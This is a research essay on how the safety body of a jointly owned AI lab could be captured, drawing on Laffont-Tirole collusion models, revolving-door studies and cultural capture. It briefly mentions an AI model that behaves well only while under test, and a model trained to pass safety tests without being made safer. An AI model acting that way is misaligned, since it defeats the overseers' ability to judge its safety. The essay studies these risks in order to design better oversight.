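| 40 | 30% | 12 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 12 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 4.8 |

The lower half of the table describes a lab where favours pass easily, perhaps because management and the safety body share an employer and a workplace. The owners save as much from rules that make favours harder to deliver as from rules that make them less worthwhile to give. Tirole suggests keeping relationships short, since people who expect to deal with each other for years can trust an unspoken bargain. He points to consulting firms, the mobile corps of French civil servants, and the anonymous reviewers of academic journals.

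Treating the 30% as fixed is a simplification. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the loss in a favour's value to the supervisor's risk aversion and finds that the loss varies with the stakes. If so, the reward would not rise in strict proportion to management's gain.

### Paying for bad news

A lab could reward a well-documented adverse finding without using cash, by giving the body more staff, more computing power or longer terms for its members. But organisations often treat the person who delays a launch as an obstacle. In the model, even an organisation that treats good and bad news alike rewards bad news too little, because management offers something for silence and the owner offers nothing to counter it.

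The reward calculated so far covers only a body that has already found something, but its members could also agree in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of deal to Tirole's model. They found that the owner can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

With the invented numbers, the effort of testing can determine whether the safety body accepts management's offer. If the body runs its tests, it expects to earn 30 one time in five, or 6 on average, minus the effort of testing. If it agrees to skip them, management saves 100 one time in five, or 20 on average, and can deliver 30% of that, which is also 6. The body would therefore accept if testing were even slightly burdensome. If the effort is as bad for its members as losing 2, the reward has to rise from 30 to 40 before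 testing is worth as much to them as skipping the tests. The increase equals the effort of testing divided by the chance of finding something, so it is small only when tests take little effort or often find something. Serious tests of whether a model helps with dangerous biology need specialists and many hours of work, and most of them may find nothing.

### Lowering the stakes

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the owner should combine rewards with measures that reduce what the supervised party stands to gain from concealment, even if this sacrifices some efficiency. In their model, Congress does this by asking a firm that claims high costs to put less effort into cutting them.

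A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose the contract pays managers for their effort, *e* units of effort are worth *e*²/2, and a low-cost firm can match a high-cost firm's results with 2 fewer units. If the contract requires 10 units from a high-cost firm, it pays 50. A low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one collects the 50, puts in 8 units worth 32, and keeps 18. If the contract requires only 6 units, the low-cost firm collects 18, puts in 4 units worth 8, and keeps 10. Congress accepts less effort from high-cost firms so that low-cost firms have less to gain from corrupting the agency.

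For a lab, the equivalent would be to weaken the link between release dates and what management cares about. The member states could leave slack in the schedule, or judge the director on several years of work instead of the next launch. In the table, cutting the gain from 100 to 40 saves the member states 3.6 per release in expected rewards. On that basis alone, the change would be worth making if the slower pace cost them less than 3.6 per release. With room for a three-month delay, engineers would also be less hurried and might make fewer mistakes, a benefit the model leaves out.

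The supervised party loses from these precautions. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a low-cost firm earns less when it can influence the agency than when it cannot, because Congress expects the attempt and cuts the firm's profit in advance. A director who understood this would want the safety body set up so that nobody could suspect it of being open to capture. The threat of capture can do harm even when few favours change hands, because an owner who designs the rules well prevents the deals by offering rewards and accepting slower schedules. A clean record therefore does not show that the precautions were unnecessary.

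Tirole thinks the same fear explains why organisations become bureaucratic. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent but have no authority to excuse the absence, because a foreman with discretion could trade it for favours. A lab's framework of fixed capability thresholds would limit a safety body in the same way. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion*, published in 1996, argues instead that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with line workers when the two sides do not know everything about each other. That assumption matters for a lab because management would usually know what the safety body had found.

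### Who else might pay for silence

Exchange theory predicts that the group offering the regulator the most will win. In the three-tier model, the group must also want evidence hidden, because hiding it is the only favour the supervisor can offer. Laffont and Tirole show that ordinary consumers have no power over the agency even if they organise, because they benefit when Congress knows the firm's costs. An interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance.

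A polluting firm and its neighbors can be unexpected allies. If a firm pollutes in proportion to what it produces, local residents want low output. In the model, a high-cost firm produces less when Congress doesn't know its costs are high. Residents would therefore pay the agency to hide proof of high costs, just as the firm would pay it to hide proof of low ones. When Congress adjusts to the residents' influence, the firm's profit rises, provided that Congress cannot shut the firm down.

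At a lab, people who want a release stopped could have a similar interest. Suppose the safety body discovers that testers got past the safeguards only by using settings no outside user could reach. A government whose own AI companies compete with the lab would gain if that discovery stayed hidden and the release was delayed. The member states would then have to reward disclosure of reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence.

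The value of capturing the safety body depends heavily on what happens when it reports nothing. If it stays silent, a release would probably proceed under the European plan, but the project would stay paused under Hastings-Woodhouse's. Laffont and Tirole analyse a related choice, whether Congress should refuse to let a high-cost firm operate. If it does, a low-cost firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs, so it has no reason to pay for the agency's silence. They find that refusal becomes more attractive the more easily interest groups can influence the agency.

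By the same reasoning, requiring proof of safety would make hiding test results much less valuable to management. If the body could not forge evidence, the risk of capture would nearly disappear. If it could accept a weak safety case as a strong one, management would try to buy its approval instead of its silence.

### When the overseer needs the industry's knowledge

The agency in this model finds its own evidence, but real overseers often have to learn from the organisations they check. In his chapter "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture" in Carpenter and Moss's collection, the Princeton political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that the more complex a field is, the more an overseer depends on the industry's expertise. This dependence matters even when nobody offers a favour. If only the engineers who built a system can explain an odd test result, their explanation is likely to end up in the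 report.

The dependence also has benefits. Reiss (2014) argues that "capture" is an unhelpful label for a close relationship between an industry and its regulator, because it condemns the relationship before anyone has examined its benefits. An industry usually has information that nobody else has, and is more willing to give it to a friendly regulator. But the member states, as owners, also need the safety body to pass on what it learns, and a friendly body might learn more from management and pass on less of it.

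The overseer's private information also complicates Tirole's advice to keep relationships short. An evaluator who leaves after a year has little time to build a tacit bargain with the lab, but also little time to understand how it trains its models.

*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models the trade-off formally. An industry spends effort to shift an official's preferences in its direction. Some of this effort only shifts preferences, while some also produces information that improves policy. The industry produces more of this useful information when it can hope to sway the official. Tai concludes that the owner generally does best with an official who can be swayed by useful information but starts out more opposed to the industry than the owner is. Such an official is generally better for the owner than one who shares the owner's preferences and is immune to influence.

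Suppose, for example, that the member states would want a three-month delay if they knew everything. If the safety body insists on three months whatever the evidence, management has no reason to investigate the safeguards further. But if it asks for four months and would accept three after seeing good evidence, management has a reason to produce that evidence. The member states then get about the delay they wanted and learn more about the model.

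Tai illustrates the argument with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which is too few to test it. He also uses "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss define it, since an official who changes course because of good evidence may be serving the public. For a lab, the result supports appointing sceptics and then letting management argue with them in technical detail, but not dinners, titles or job offers, which shift opinions without improving anyone's knowledge.

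### A safety body that borrows its instruments

In several ways, a safety body fits the three-tier model better than most regulators do. The member states would lack the time and skill to test the lab's AI models themselves. The body would test them on the lab's computers, with access arranged by management, so management would usually know what it had found. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm has this knowledge, because a firm cannot pay to suppress proof it does not know about.

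The body's dependence on the lab creates a weakness that the model leaves out. Laffont and Tirole take the chance of finding proof as given and suggest thinking of it as fixed by the agency's investigation budget. Management could lower that chance by handing over an early version of the model, withholding logs or keeping the body short of computing power. If adverse evidence then turned up at one release in twenty instead of one in five, the expected cost of rewards would fall from 6 to 1.5. The member states would see a cheaper safety body that raised fewer alarms, and management would have got what it wanted without offering anyone a favour. A larger reward would encourage the body to look harder but would not supply missing logs. A right of access in the founding agreement could help the body obtain them, especially if it could report a refusal directly to the member states.

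The member states would struggle to notice the change from the body's record, because even at the original rate of one in five, an honest body would find nothing in ten releases in a row about 11% of the time.

### When the evidence is a matter of judgement

The theory fits the evidence itself less well. In the three-month case, the transcripts in which untrained people obtained help with dangerous biology are close to what Laffont and Tirole have in mind, because the safety body could withhold them, though it could hardly invent them without leaving traces in the lab's logs. But the conclusion that the model is too dangerous to release is a different kind of evidence, because someone has to judge whether the instructions would work, whether a beginner could follow them, and whether the public version's safeguards would have stopped the conversation. Honest experts may disagree about each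 of these.

A body that wanted to please management could therefore hand over every transcript and describe the risk as moderate. It would have hidden no evidence, so the member states could not penalise it for concealment by withholding a reward. They would also struggle to tell a softened judgement from a sincere one, or from one reached because the body's members had come to share management's beliefs.

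Paying for bad news has a further drawback when evidence is soft. If an adverse report earns 30 and the body decides what counts as adverse, it has a reason to call borderline results alarming. The member states could pay only for findings that a second team reproduces from the logs. This would restore something like hard evidence, but it would draw the body towards dangers that are easy to demonstrate and away from harder ones, such as a model that behaves well only while it is under test.

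Laffont and Tirole analyze one case of soft information, in which a firm serves two groups of customers and knows which is cheaper to serve but cannot prove it to Congress. The group that is more expensive to serve may pay the firm to lie so that the group gets the lower price. When the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to ignore the firm's claim and charge everyone the same. A lab could likewise delay the release of every model above a given capability level by a fixed period, whatever the safety body reported. This rule would remove any reason to distort the report over small questions of timing, but it would handle serious dangers badly, because that is where the report's content matters most.

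When the cost difference is large, the firm in the model has to work so much harder to keep up the lie that the expensive group cannot pay it enough to make up for the effort. Management would face no such automatic penalty for exaggerating an AI model's safety. It would be penalized only if the AI model later did harm and somebody traced the harm to the lab.

The model's other solution is to use one group against another. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress may sometimes do best to let the cheap customers pay the firm to tell the truth, because those customers know the truth themselves and can pay only for an accurate claim. At a lab, the member states' public health and biosecurity agencies could play this part only if they had their own access to the transcripts and logs. A summary from the safety body would leave them as dependent on it as the member states are.

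## Do overseers go easy on organisations that may later hire them?

In the three-tier model, a favour loses some of its value on the way from management to the safety body. A job offer loses less than most, because the lab may want the person anyway and nobody has to hide the salary. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations it oversees, therefore suspect that officials go easy on firms that might hire them.

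### Why a firm would hire its overseer

Critics of such hiring assume that firms hire officials as a reward for past favours or for their influence over former colleagues, which gives officials who expect this a reason to be lenient. But a firm may also want someone who knows the rules thoroughly and can find the weak points in its own work. Officials who expect that have a reason to become good at the job and show it, which usually means being tough. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the leniency hypothesis "rent seeking" and the toughness hypothesis "human capital".

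Tough regulation does not always serve the public, because officials might make rules needlessly complicated so that firms will later pay for help with them. Brezis and Cariolle (2017) model this in *The Revolving Door*. Their regulator spends effort in office on unnecessary rules and useful connections, then legally sells the resulting knowledge and contacts, or "bureaucratic capital", to the industry. The equivalent at a lab would be a safety framework so intricate that management needs someone who helped write it to get a model approved.

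### Where researchers found toughness

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether prosecutors also opened a criminal case, and by whether the SEC lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

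In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for law firms had won larger sums than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures. The difference was larger among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when they joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

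The study by deHaan and colleagues covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. The safest way for a lawyer to please a future employer would be to never file charges, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs that lawyers did this and found none, but they could not test it directly. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's departing staff inconclusive.

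Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when their agency is strict. But departures rose when an agency issued more of its most severe orders in a state, though arrivals rose about six times as much. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". The evidence is indirect because it covers whole agencies and does not show whether the people who left had been strict themselves. Departures may have risen because banks under pressure need more staff who understand the regulator.

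Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) uses data on executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by 0.6% on average relative to its industry. Investors might have expected gentler treatment from regulators or better management, but the firm's later behaviour favours the second explanation. In the next quarter, the volatility specific to its shares was lower by about 7.5% of the average, and its leverage fell. Neither happened when the former regulator came from an agency that did not oversee the firm.

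Shive and Forster also found little evidence that regulators were less active or imposed lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. Their data are limited to public enforcement, so they conclude only that any trade of favours for jobs "is not flagrant".

More recently, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found a similar result among senior federal regulators across a much wider range of agencies. Those who went through the revolving door issued more enforcement actions than those who did not, and oversaw more rules and more complicated ones. The researchers take this as evidence against capture. The additional enforcement supports them, but Brezis and Cariolle would also expect complicated rules from officials preparing to sell their expertise.

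### Where researchers found leniency

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a working paper by Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018, revised 2024), links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that some of those examiners later joined. A supervisor must sign off each decision, but this is mostly a formality. The application's cover sheet names both the law firm and the examiner, so each knows who the other is.

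Patent examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than applications from other firms, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The smallest estimate allows for some examiners being more generous and some firms filing better applications. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners could not have picked easy ones from a firm they favoured.

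This still leaves a way for the result to mislead. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a short equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

*y* is the protection the examiner grants, *x* is how much the examiner would like to work for the firm, and *η* and *ε* together are the protection the examiner believes the firm deserves. Capture means that *θ* is greater than zero, so that wanting the job itself raises the grant. The difficulty is that *η* may be correlated with *x*. An examiner who receives excellent work from one firm may approve it and also come to admire the firm. Grants and hiring would then be correlated even if *θ* were zero.

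Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for differences in examiners' job prospects that had nothing to do with the quality of the applications. Examiners cannot know which firm will have a vacancy, but they often know where they want to live. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as the one that eventually hired them. This leniency was weaker in recessions, when firms hired few examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, whereas those who stayed did not. Admiration for one firm's work is unlikely to explain all of these patterns.

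The favoured patents were also weaker, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these findings do not imply an explicit bargain, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same results.

Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, behave similarly. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but found no sign that they inflated those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which they call modest. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that equity analysts also gave biased forecasts, price targets and recommendations in the last year before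 they joined a company they covered.

### Skilled in general, kind to one bank

These results conflict less than they seem to, as a study of the rating agency Moody's shows. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts who rated 24,406 securities, mostly built from pools of loans, between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy.

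Kempf found that Moody's analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the average for similar work were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. She also estimated how much the prospect of such a job improved analysts' accuracy, using periods when banks suddenly wanted more staff and the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. General optimism did not help an analyst find a job, but optimism about one bank's deals did raise the chance of a job at that bank.

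An official can be careful in general and still be generous to one prospective employer. A study that compares the overall records of officials who leave and officials who stay may therefore show only the care. Tabakovic and Wollmann found the generosity because they compared how each examiner treated different firms. The studies also differ in what the future employer had to gain.

| Study | Decision | Later employer | Pattern |
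|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Civil case against a company | Law firm that defends companies against the SEC | Tougher |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | One examiner's ruling on an application | Law firm that files applications | More lenient |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Rating of a company | The company itself | More lenient |
| Kempf | Rating of a security | Bank that brings such securities to market | More accurate overall, but kinder to the later employer |

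A patent examiner can directly benefit a patent firm, almost single-handedly, by approving its application. By contrast, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC can gain from tough enforcement. Large damages hurt its clients, but they also give other companies a reason to pay for a good defence, and the lawyer who won them has shown that they know how the SEC wins. The SEC lawyers were probably tough because the defence side, where they were heading, valued toughness. According to ProMarket, none of the enforcement lawyers whom one researcher identified as working at the SEC in 2015 left for traditional litigation on behalf of shareholders, so they were not preparing to join the companies' opponents.

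Skill must also be visible before it can attract an employer, whereas a firm that receives a favour always knows about it. Court records show every law firm what an SEC lawyer achieved, and investors eventually learn which ratings were wrong. But hardly anyone other than the applicant notices when a patent examiner rejects a weak claim.

### One employer behind every decision

A safety body inside a jointly owned lab would resemble the patent office more than the SEC. A few specialists would make the decisions, and management would gain directly from favourable ones. If the lab classified the findings, almost nobody else could judge the quality of the specialists' work.

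The body would also oversee only one organisation, whereas Moody's analysts rated securities from many banks, so any leniency towards a future employer affected a small part of their work. ProMarket reported that Kempf regarded such cases as rare. A member of the safety body who hoped to work for the lab would have that in mind at every release.

Overseers would have other possible employers, though probably not many. People who can test the most capable models already move among AI companies, independent evaluators and governments. Under Forethought's plan, the contractor building the model would be the company under oversight and might also offer the best salaries. An evaluation company that wanted work from the lab might hesitate to hire someone whom management disliked. The patent examiners' leniency towards nearby firms suggests that people try to stay on good terms with anyone who might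 hire them, even without an offer. A rival AI company might instead welcome a specialist who had held up the lab's releases for longer than the evidence justified.

In the three-month case, the specialist who got past the safeguards and obtained help with dangerous biology has little reason to hide the finding, because it demonstrates a skill that any AI developer would pay for. The temptation to go easy on the lab comes when the safety body must decide whether the lab needs three months to repair the safeguards or can release on time with a quick fix. Job prospects could therefore improve the testing but soften the recommendation, much as Moody's analysts were accurate overall but lenient towards one bank. Publishing the test methods, and the results once it was safe to do so, would let other employers recognise good work, so a specialist's reputation would depend less on management's opinion.

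The lab's own records would contain too few decisions to reveal a modest bias. Suppose that members who later joined the lab approved 71.5% of releases and the others approved 63%. These figures apply the smallest gap in the patent study to that office's average grant rate. An investigator would need about 470 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. At four releases a year, with one decision per release, that would take more than two centuries. The founders would therefore have to write rules about later jobs without waiting for evidence from the lab.

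Some members might be national officials on secondment, who would return to their posts at home. None of the studies above followed people whose next employer was settled in advance, so they offer only indirect guidance. A secure post should make management's job offers less tempting, although an official could still resign and join the lab. But the official would have more reason to care what their government thought of each recommendation, so a ministry eager for the release could have the influence that a bank had over a Moody's analyst.

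### What a cooling-off period can do

A cooling-off period bars former officials from taking certain jobs, or from dealing with their old agency, for a fixed time. American bank regulators may not accept pay from an institution they supervised until one year after they leave, according to Lucca and colleagues. The rule for senior SEC officials is looser. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of clients for a year, but he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Sheila Bair, who led the federal agency that insures bank deposits, has called for a lifetime ban on working for institutions one has regulated, PBS reported.

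A short ban on joining the lab does little to reduce the value of a future job there. Suppose a specialist could earn $250,000 a year more at the lab than elsewhere for the last ten years of a career. A one-year ban would cut the total gain by only 10%, from $2.5 million to $2.25 million. It would also add some uncertainty, since management may not keep a place open for a year.

The ban is more useful for limiting the harm former regulators could do after they move. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* warns that they may use their inside knowledge on behalf of their new employers. Somebody who designed the safety body's tests could help the lab train a model to pass them without making it safer. A year's delay would help if the body replaced its tests during that time.

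Longer or broader bans have drawbacks. Kempf's results imply that barring Moody's analysts from investment banks entirely would remove one of their main reasons to work hard, unless Moody's rewarded them in some other way. She expects a narrow ban, covering only firms that an analyst has recently rated, to weaken that motive less. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency but don't recommend restrictions on that basis, because a ban might discourage talented people from taking the job.

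Lucca and colleagues make the same argument about bank regulatory agencies, which already have trouble keeping educated staff. Staff with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, and the median stay was six years. About 88% of the people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. This shows that many regulators value the freedom to leave, but the researchers did not test how many would have refused the job under a stricter rule.

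A ban on later employment would probably make recruitment harder for a lab's safety body than for a ratings agency. A Moody's analyst barred from joining one bank could still apply to others. There would be only one international lab and few comparable employers, so even a narrow ban could rule out most of the jobs a specialist wants. Under Forethought's limit on unapproved training runs, the project would be nearly the only place to build the most powerful models, so a ban on joining it would keep former members out of nearly all of that work. Their knowledge would also become outdated quickly during the ban.

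A lighter rule is for officials to withdraw from decisions about a firm once they start discussing a job with it. This suits the final-year bias that Lourie found, and it is practical for a rating analyst, who can hand one bank's deals to a colleague. But a member of the safety body oversees only the lab, so withdrawing would mean leaving. The founding agreement could require members to report any approach from the lab or its contractor and to stop work as soon as they pursue it, with full pay until the cooling-off period ends.

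The founders could also set different limits for different roles. The people who vote on releases can do the biggest favours for a future employer, so they could face a ban of several years, while those who only run tests could face a shorter one. This would make it easier to recruit testers, who are likely to be the scarcer group. The drawback is that a tester can also do management a favour by not looking very hard, a possibility that deHaan and colleagues could not rule out at the SEC.

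Higher pay would partly offset the difficulty of recruiting members, and deHaan and colleagues mention matching law-firm salaries as an alternative to restrictions. The member states could also promise departing members a post in a national regulator or research institute. Members would then need management's goodwill less, but governments could offer the posts in return for recommendations that suit them.

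## Can overseers be captured without being offered anything?

Each influence described so far works only on overseers who want something management can give, such as computing power or a later job. Kwak (2014), a law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that an industry can also win over officials who want nothing from it and sincerely believe they are serving the public. Kwak calls this cultural capture. Others call it cognitive capture, a term the economist Willem Buiter applied to officials who take on an industry's outlook "as if by osmosis".

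Kwak begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said state law did not allow. During the lawsuit the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because the state's rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley in the Supreme Court, but the Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank.

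Other agencies made similar choices in the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection laws against some mortgage lenders, and the SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

Kwak wants to explain why officials so often chose the argument the banks preferred when the evidence made it hard to settle which side was right. He does not claim that banks bought these decisions, most of which had a respectable argument behind them. For example, a bank that does not have to follow fifty states' rules on fees might offer cheaper credit.

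### Identity, status and relationships

He argues that officials lean towards people they see as like themselves, people they look up to and people they know. One meeting can involve all three. A bank's lawyer may have gone to the same law school as the official, earn several times as much, and have children at the same school as the official's, none of which has any bearing on whether the bank is right.

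Psychologists can create a sense of group identity by sorting strangers into groups at random or by some trivial trait. In many experiments, the strangers then treat members of their own group better. In one experiment that Kwak cites, people gave more money to their own group, rewarded its members more readily and punished them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they were assigned to platoons at random.

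Financial regulators had several reasons to see bankers as part of their own group. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists, so officials often dealt with lobbyists who had recently been regulators themselves. Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do it. When staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, a bank regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive there who had mistaken the regulator for one of the visitors.

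Status can affect behaviour even when people have done nothing to earn it. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. The stars then received better offers in a bargaining game. People also copy those they admire, even on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. Before the financial crisis, regulators in New York and Washington could see how much money bankers made, and at one point finance hired 40% of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work.

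Finance drew some of its prestige from academia. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to set their own capital requirements. The existing rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had been tested little in practice, but famous economists supported them, and a regulator who could not follow the mathematics had little else to judge them by.

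Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially others they will meet again. Supermarket cashiers in one study worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could see them, but only if their shifts overlapped often. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, estimated that probably more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

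The experiments make it plausible that these influences affect regulators, but they provide little evidence of how strongly. Most of them measured how generous or trusting strangers were with small sums of money, which is quite different from how an official weighs evidence under formal procedures. Kwak also cites research on priming, in which subtly reminding people of one of their identities changes how they perform, but other laboratories have failed to reproduce many priming results.

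Kwak doesn't think cultural capture explains deregulation by itself. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already favoured lighter rules before they met a bank's lobbyists. People have always had friends and admired the successful, so Kwak has to explain why this mattered more in the two decades before the crisis. He points to the growing complexity of finance, which made proposals harder to judge on their merits, and to the widening pay gap between banks and agencies.

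### The Dutch supervisors

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. For *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan surveyed supervisors of financial firms at the Dutch central bank, where both worked, and at the Dutch financial markets authority. Their analysis covers 254 supervisors, who had worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years before joining.

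The supervisors rated how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Other statements measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match supervisors with their managers' ratings. Instead, they asked each supervisor to rate their own work as their boss would.

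Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector identified with it more. Those who identified with it more rated their own work lower, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of identification. This link was weaker among people who identified strongly as supervisors. For those one standard deviation above average on that measure, a past career in the sector had no detectable effect on self-rated performance through identification with the sector.

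Supervisors' identification with the sector was almost unrelated to their performance, with a correlation of −0.05 that was not statistically significant. A negative link appears when the analysis compares supervisors who identify equally strongly with their profession. Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better ratings and so concealed the link. Controlling for professional identity is legitimate, but the supervisors who felt closest to the banks did not, as a group, report doing noticeably worse work. A previous career in the sector also had a tiny effect through identification, with about six extra years lowering performance by roughly 0.03 standard deviations.

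Self-rated performance is also a poor measure of capture. The average rating was 6.06 out of 7, and the ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal annual evaluations. Veltrop and de Haan call their findings evidence of leniency, but they did not measure whether anyone had treated a bank leniently. The measure would fail where cultural capture had gone furthest, because if a whole agency shared the banks' outlook, its managers would approve of lenient work, and a supervisor who imagined the boss's rating would report a high one.

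Their conclusions about staff rotation are also open to question. They argue that rotation would do little because they do not find that supervisors' identification with the sector depends on length of service. But in their own regression, longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the sector (coefficient 0.14, statistically significant). Years of contact may have caused this, which would support Tirole's advice to keep relationships short. Or the supervisors who disliked the sector may have left sooner.

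In a later study, Veltrop and colleagues combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies. They found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient as a result. Past experience in the sector increased leniency by strengthening this identification, though again less so among supervisors with a strong professional identity. This is better evidence because it concerns leniency itself, but it comes from the same small country and partly the same research.

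*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, found 39 relevant studies, which described cultural capture in seven different ways and proposed ten mechanisms for it. The review defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behaviour into line with those of the people they regulate and push other viewpoints aside. It also proposes 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for. Researchers were still drawing up such a list in 2025, which shows how little they had measured.

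### A theory that fits every outcome

The main objection to cultural capture is that nobody can tell it apart from honest agreement. Suppose a regulator believes that free financial markets help the public. She may have reached this view by reading economics, or because she admires the bankers who hold it. Her votes, memos and account of her reasons could be identical in both cases. Bribes and suppressed findings leave records, but a belief absorbed from friends leaves no comparable evidence.

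The theory can also explain the opposite result. Everyone belongs to several groups, so an investigator who knows what an official decided can usually find a group that would explain it. Kwak says that financial regulators sided with banks because they identified with them, and that the Environmental Protection Agency is tougher on industry because its staff identify with protecting the environment. Some critics of that agency say environmental groups have captured it. If decisions for and against an industry both confirm the theory, neither is evidence for it.

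Even when officials hold a false belief, they may not have got it from the industry. Rilinger, in *Who captures whom*, studied why regulators failed to notice that sellers had the power to push up prices in California's electricity markets from 1998. He argues that some misperceptions take longer to form than others, so different relationships may be responsible for them. For example, an official might have learned a mistake at university, before she met anyone from the industry.

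Kwak accepts much of this. He had already written in 2014 that it would usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture had decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he wrote, "I completely concede the identification problem." He added that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find.

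But Kwak still thought some cases were clear. His example was the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. James Kidney, a lawyer at the SEC, wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives, but his superiors refused. Kwak quotes an email in which the official leading the investigations of complex mortgage securities expressed sympathy for people accused of securities offences, describing them as good people who had done one bad thing. Kidney had warned colleagues against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures".

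The email shows sympathy, as Kwak's theory predicts, but it doesn't show that sympathy decided the case. Legal caution could also explain the decision, since Kwak admits he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case. So could the revolving door, since Robert Khuzami, the enforcement director who finally opposed Kidney, later joined a law firm, although nothing Kwak cites shows that this influenced him.

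Despite the objection, cultural capture is still defensible as a claim about risk. It is close to useless for judging a single decision, as Kwak told ProMarket, but the experiments and the Dutch research give it some support as a description of the conditions under which overseers' judgement is likely to drift. Kwak argues that ignoring the risk because nobody can prove it would also be a choice, and would leave rules that guard only against bribery. That is a fair argument for light precautions but a weak one for burdensome ones.

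The claim can also be tested more directly than Kwak suggests. Researchers could give officials identical submissions and vary only the named author. The name should make no difference if the argument persuades by its content. If identity, status or friendship sways officials, the same argument should do better under a familiar or famous name. Officials may reasonably trust a source that has been right before, so the comparison would need to allow for each author's record, but any trust beyond that would be hard to call honest agreement.

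### When both sides know the same things

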